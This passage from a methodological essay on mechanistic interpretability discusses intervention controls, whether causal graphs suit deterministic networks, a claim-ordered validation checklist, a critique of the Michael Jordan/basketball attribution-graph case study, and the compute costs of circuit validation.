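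The control also has to change the activation by about as much as the intervention being tested. Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $h$ moves the activation by $|v \cdot h|$. If $h$ is (3, 0.5), removing the first coordinate moves it by 3 and removing the second moves it by 0.5, even though both directions have length 1. The study's one positive result, from Llama-3.2-1B, did not meet this requirement. The cue intervention changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled-label control and twelve times as much as the random one.

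The researchers fixed the layer, controls and thresholds before they looked at the test data, and they chose the layer by how well it encoded the cue instead of by how well the intervention worked. This mattered in the same small model, where removing the cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the data reserved for final design choices, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but an effect of −0.0006 on the test data, with an interval that included zero.

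Passing doesn't show that an intervention acts through the pathway the model normally uses. A direction like the one Makelov and colleagues found could beat a scrambled-label control on new prompts because it distinguishes the two names, even though it acts through a dormant pathway. The study reports a failure only as "not established" for that intervention at that site, since the model might encode the variable elsewhere or in a form the intervention can't change.

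### Do standard causal graphs fit neural networks?

Circuit researchers usually take their account of causation from structural causal models, which represent causes as arrows in a graph without loops. Such a graph is faithful if two variables are independent exactly when the arrows imply they are. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* argues that no such graph can be faithful to a network's activations, because earlier activations completely determine later ones.

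If $b = 2a$ and $c = 3b$, the graph is $a \to b \to c$. The value of $a$ determines $b$, so once we know $a$, learning $c$ adds no information about $b$. This makes $b$ and $c$ independent given $a$, although an arrow connects them. Every other pair is also independent given the third variable. No arrangement of arrows can represent both these independences and the fact that all three variables vary together.

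This is a serious problem for inferring the graph from recorded activations. It matters less for patching, because researchers already know a network's connections and can change $b$ to see whether $c$ changes. But if they change $b$ while leaving $a$ alone, $b$ no longer equals $2a$, which never happens naturally. Determinism therefore helps explain why interventions so often produce unnatural states, but it doesn't invalidate the interventions.

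The post recommends alternatives such as factored space models and causal spaces. Causal spaces don't require researchers to choose the variables first, which is useful when nobody knows the right units of a language model. But the post gives no example of a circuit where one of these frameworks would reverse the result of a standard intervention.

### A checklist ordered by claim

A researcher who makes a stronger claim needs more checks. Each row in this table adds to the rows above it.

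| Claim | Checks | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| These parts can change the output | Fix the prediction in advance. Compare with random and scrambled-label directions that change the activation equally. Report every layer and strength tried. | The controls work as well, or the effect appears at only a few of the settings. |
| The model relies on them for ordinary inputs | Test natural strengths as well as large ones. Both corrupt and restore the parts. Use held-out inputs. | Neither corrupting nor restoring has an effect at natural strength. |
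| They work by the described route | Measure intermediate steps as well as the output. Block the proposed route. Clamp later units to their natural ranges. | The output changes without the intermediate steps, or still changes when the route is blocked. |
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | Repeat the discovery on new samples and on a random network. Test the parts outside the circuit. | Another circuit does equally well, or the remaining parts can do the task. |

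A prediction should state how large an effect it expects, so that it can clearly fail. An example is "Removing A will lower B by at least half, and no more than one in 20 random features will do the same." Without a size, "Removing A will lower B" is hard to refute, because almost any two connected parts will show some effect.

Reporting every setting matters because a search over many settings is likely to produce a false positive. With 18 layers and five strengths, there are 90 combinations. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 99%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers give similar results, but readers can't estimate it without knowing how many settings the researchers tried. Reporting every strength also gives readers the dose-response curve.

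The case for testing the parts outside a circuit comes from subcircuits 34 and 44 of the small XOR network. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when the researchers corrupted or restored the subcircuit itself. When *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* corrupted or restored everything outside the subcircuit, only number 34 got the top score. But versions of number 34 with the same nodes and different edges still tied, so this check did not narrow the explanations to one either.

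Measuring a circuit's intermediate steps is not enough to confirm their labels, because a feature's activation can rise and fall as predicted even if its label is too broad or too narrow. Causal scrubbing tests labels more directly because it swaps only activations that the labels treat as equivalent.

### Michael Jordan and basketball

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", 18L predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including basketball and football. Another starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball-related features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

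Ameisen and colleagues ablated the two starting groups separately. Each ablation had a large effect on the answer, "basketball", and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing a group of features for discussions of basketball, an intermediate step on the Michael Jordan path, also had a large effect on the answer. The researchers concluded that these results confirm the parallel paths.

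The experiment meets part of the checklist. The graph predicted the direction of the effects, and the researchers measured other groups of features as well as the answer. But the case study uses only one prompt, with no random features for comparison and no test that restores the Michael Jordan features in another prompt. The researchers also didn't set a limit on how large the effect on the other group could be before the paths stopped counting as separate. The choice of layer may have favoured a large effect, as in the acronym experiment.

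Some of the evidence that the paths are separate was almost guaranteed. In a language model like 18L, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The word "sport" comes after "Jordan", so ablating features at "sport" can't affect features at "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues don't discuss this. Ablating the Michael Jordan features is a more informative test, because they could affect the later sport features. But the researchers held attention patterns fixed, which blocks one route for that effect. Steering is also almost certain to confirm any direct effect in the graph.

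A better test would use the graph's prediction about football. Suppose the logits are 10 for "basketball" and 7 for "football". The sport path adds 4 to each, while the Michael Jordan path adds 3 to "basketball" and takes 1 from "football". The graph then predicts the following (with made-up numbers):

| Intervention | "basketball" | "football" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 3 |
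| Remove the sport path | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the Michael Jordan path | 7 | 8 | −1 |

Removing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features lowers the logit for "basketball", but only removing the Michael Jordan features puts "football" ahead of it. If removing the sport features also put "football" ahead, or if removing the Michael Jordan features lowered both logits equally, the graph would be wrong about the roles of the two paths.

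Researchers could test whether the paths are separate by removing the Michael Jordan features while holding the sport features at their original values and letting attention respond. If "basketball" fell about as far as it did when the sport features were free to change, the effect must have bypassed them. If most of the fall disappeared, most of the effect went through the sport features, which would refute the claim of separate paths.

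The claim that the Michael Jordan features promote "basketball" at all needs a different test. Researchers could remove these features at natural strength and also copy them into a prompt about a hockey player. If neither change affected the model's prediction of "basketball" more than an equally large change to random features, the results would not support the claim.

Even if the claim passed, the label might need changing. The Michael Jordan group includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. If the features had the same effect when copied from a prompt about a famous actor, "Michael Jordan" would be the wrong label.

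### What full validation costs

Fixing predictions in advance and reporting every setting take almost no extra work, and testing a control direction takes little more compute than the original intervention. Repeating circuit discovery can take much more. In Khadka's comparison, ACDC ran GPT-2 small 11,918 times to find one store-sentence circuit, so finding circuits in 100 resampled datasets would take about 1.2 million runs. EAP-IG needs far fewer runs, but for several behaviours it had to keep most of the 3,000 candidate edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.9.

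Circuit tracing also requires a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. Researchers can reuse a transcoder for any number of prompts, but to test whether a circuit depends on the particular one they used, they would have to train others. Training five in total would take over 19,000 hours.

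Choosing the layer before the main test can save more computation than it uses. Suppose researchers test a group of features and 20 random controls on 100 prompts, with five strengths and 18 choices of layer. This takes 189,000 runs. If they first choose one layer using separate prompts, the main test takes 10,500 runs, and its result isn't inflated by a search over layers.

How many of these checks are worth doing depends on how the explanation will be used. A researcher looking for ideas can start with a large steering effect and a few controls, because later experiments will expose most mistakes. A company that steers a model in its product should focus its testing on prompts like those its customers write, and it may not need to know how the steering produces its effect. An engineer who deletes a circuit to remove a dangerous capability needs the check in the last row of the checklist.

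The requirements are strictest when a developer cites a circuit as evidence that a model is safe. A successful steering experiment on selected prompts shows that the developer can change the behaviour in those cases. It doesn't show that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour, and neither would further tests of the same circuit. A better use of additional compute is to search for inputs that produce the behaviour while the circuit is switched off.
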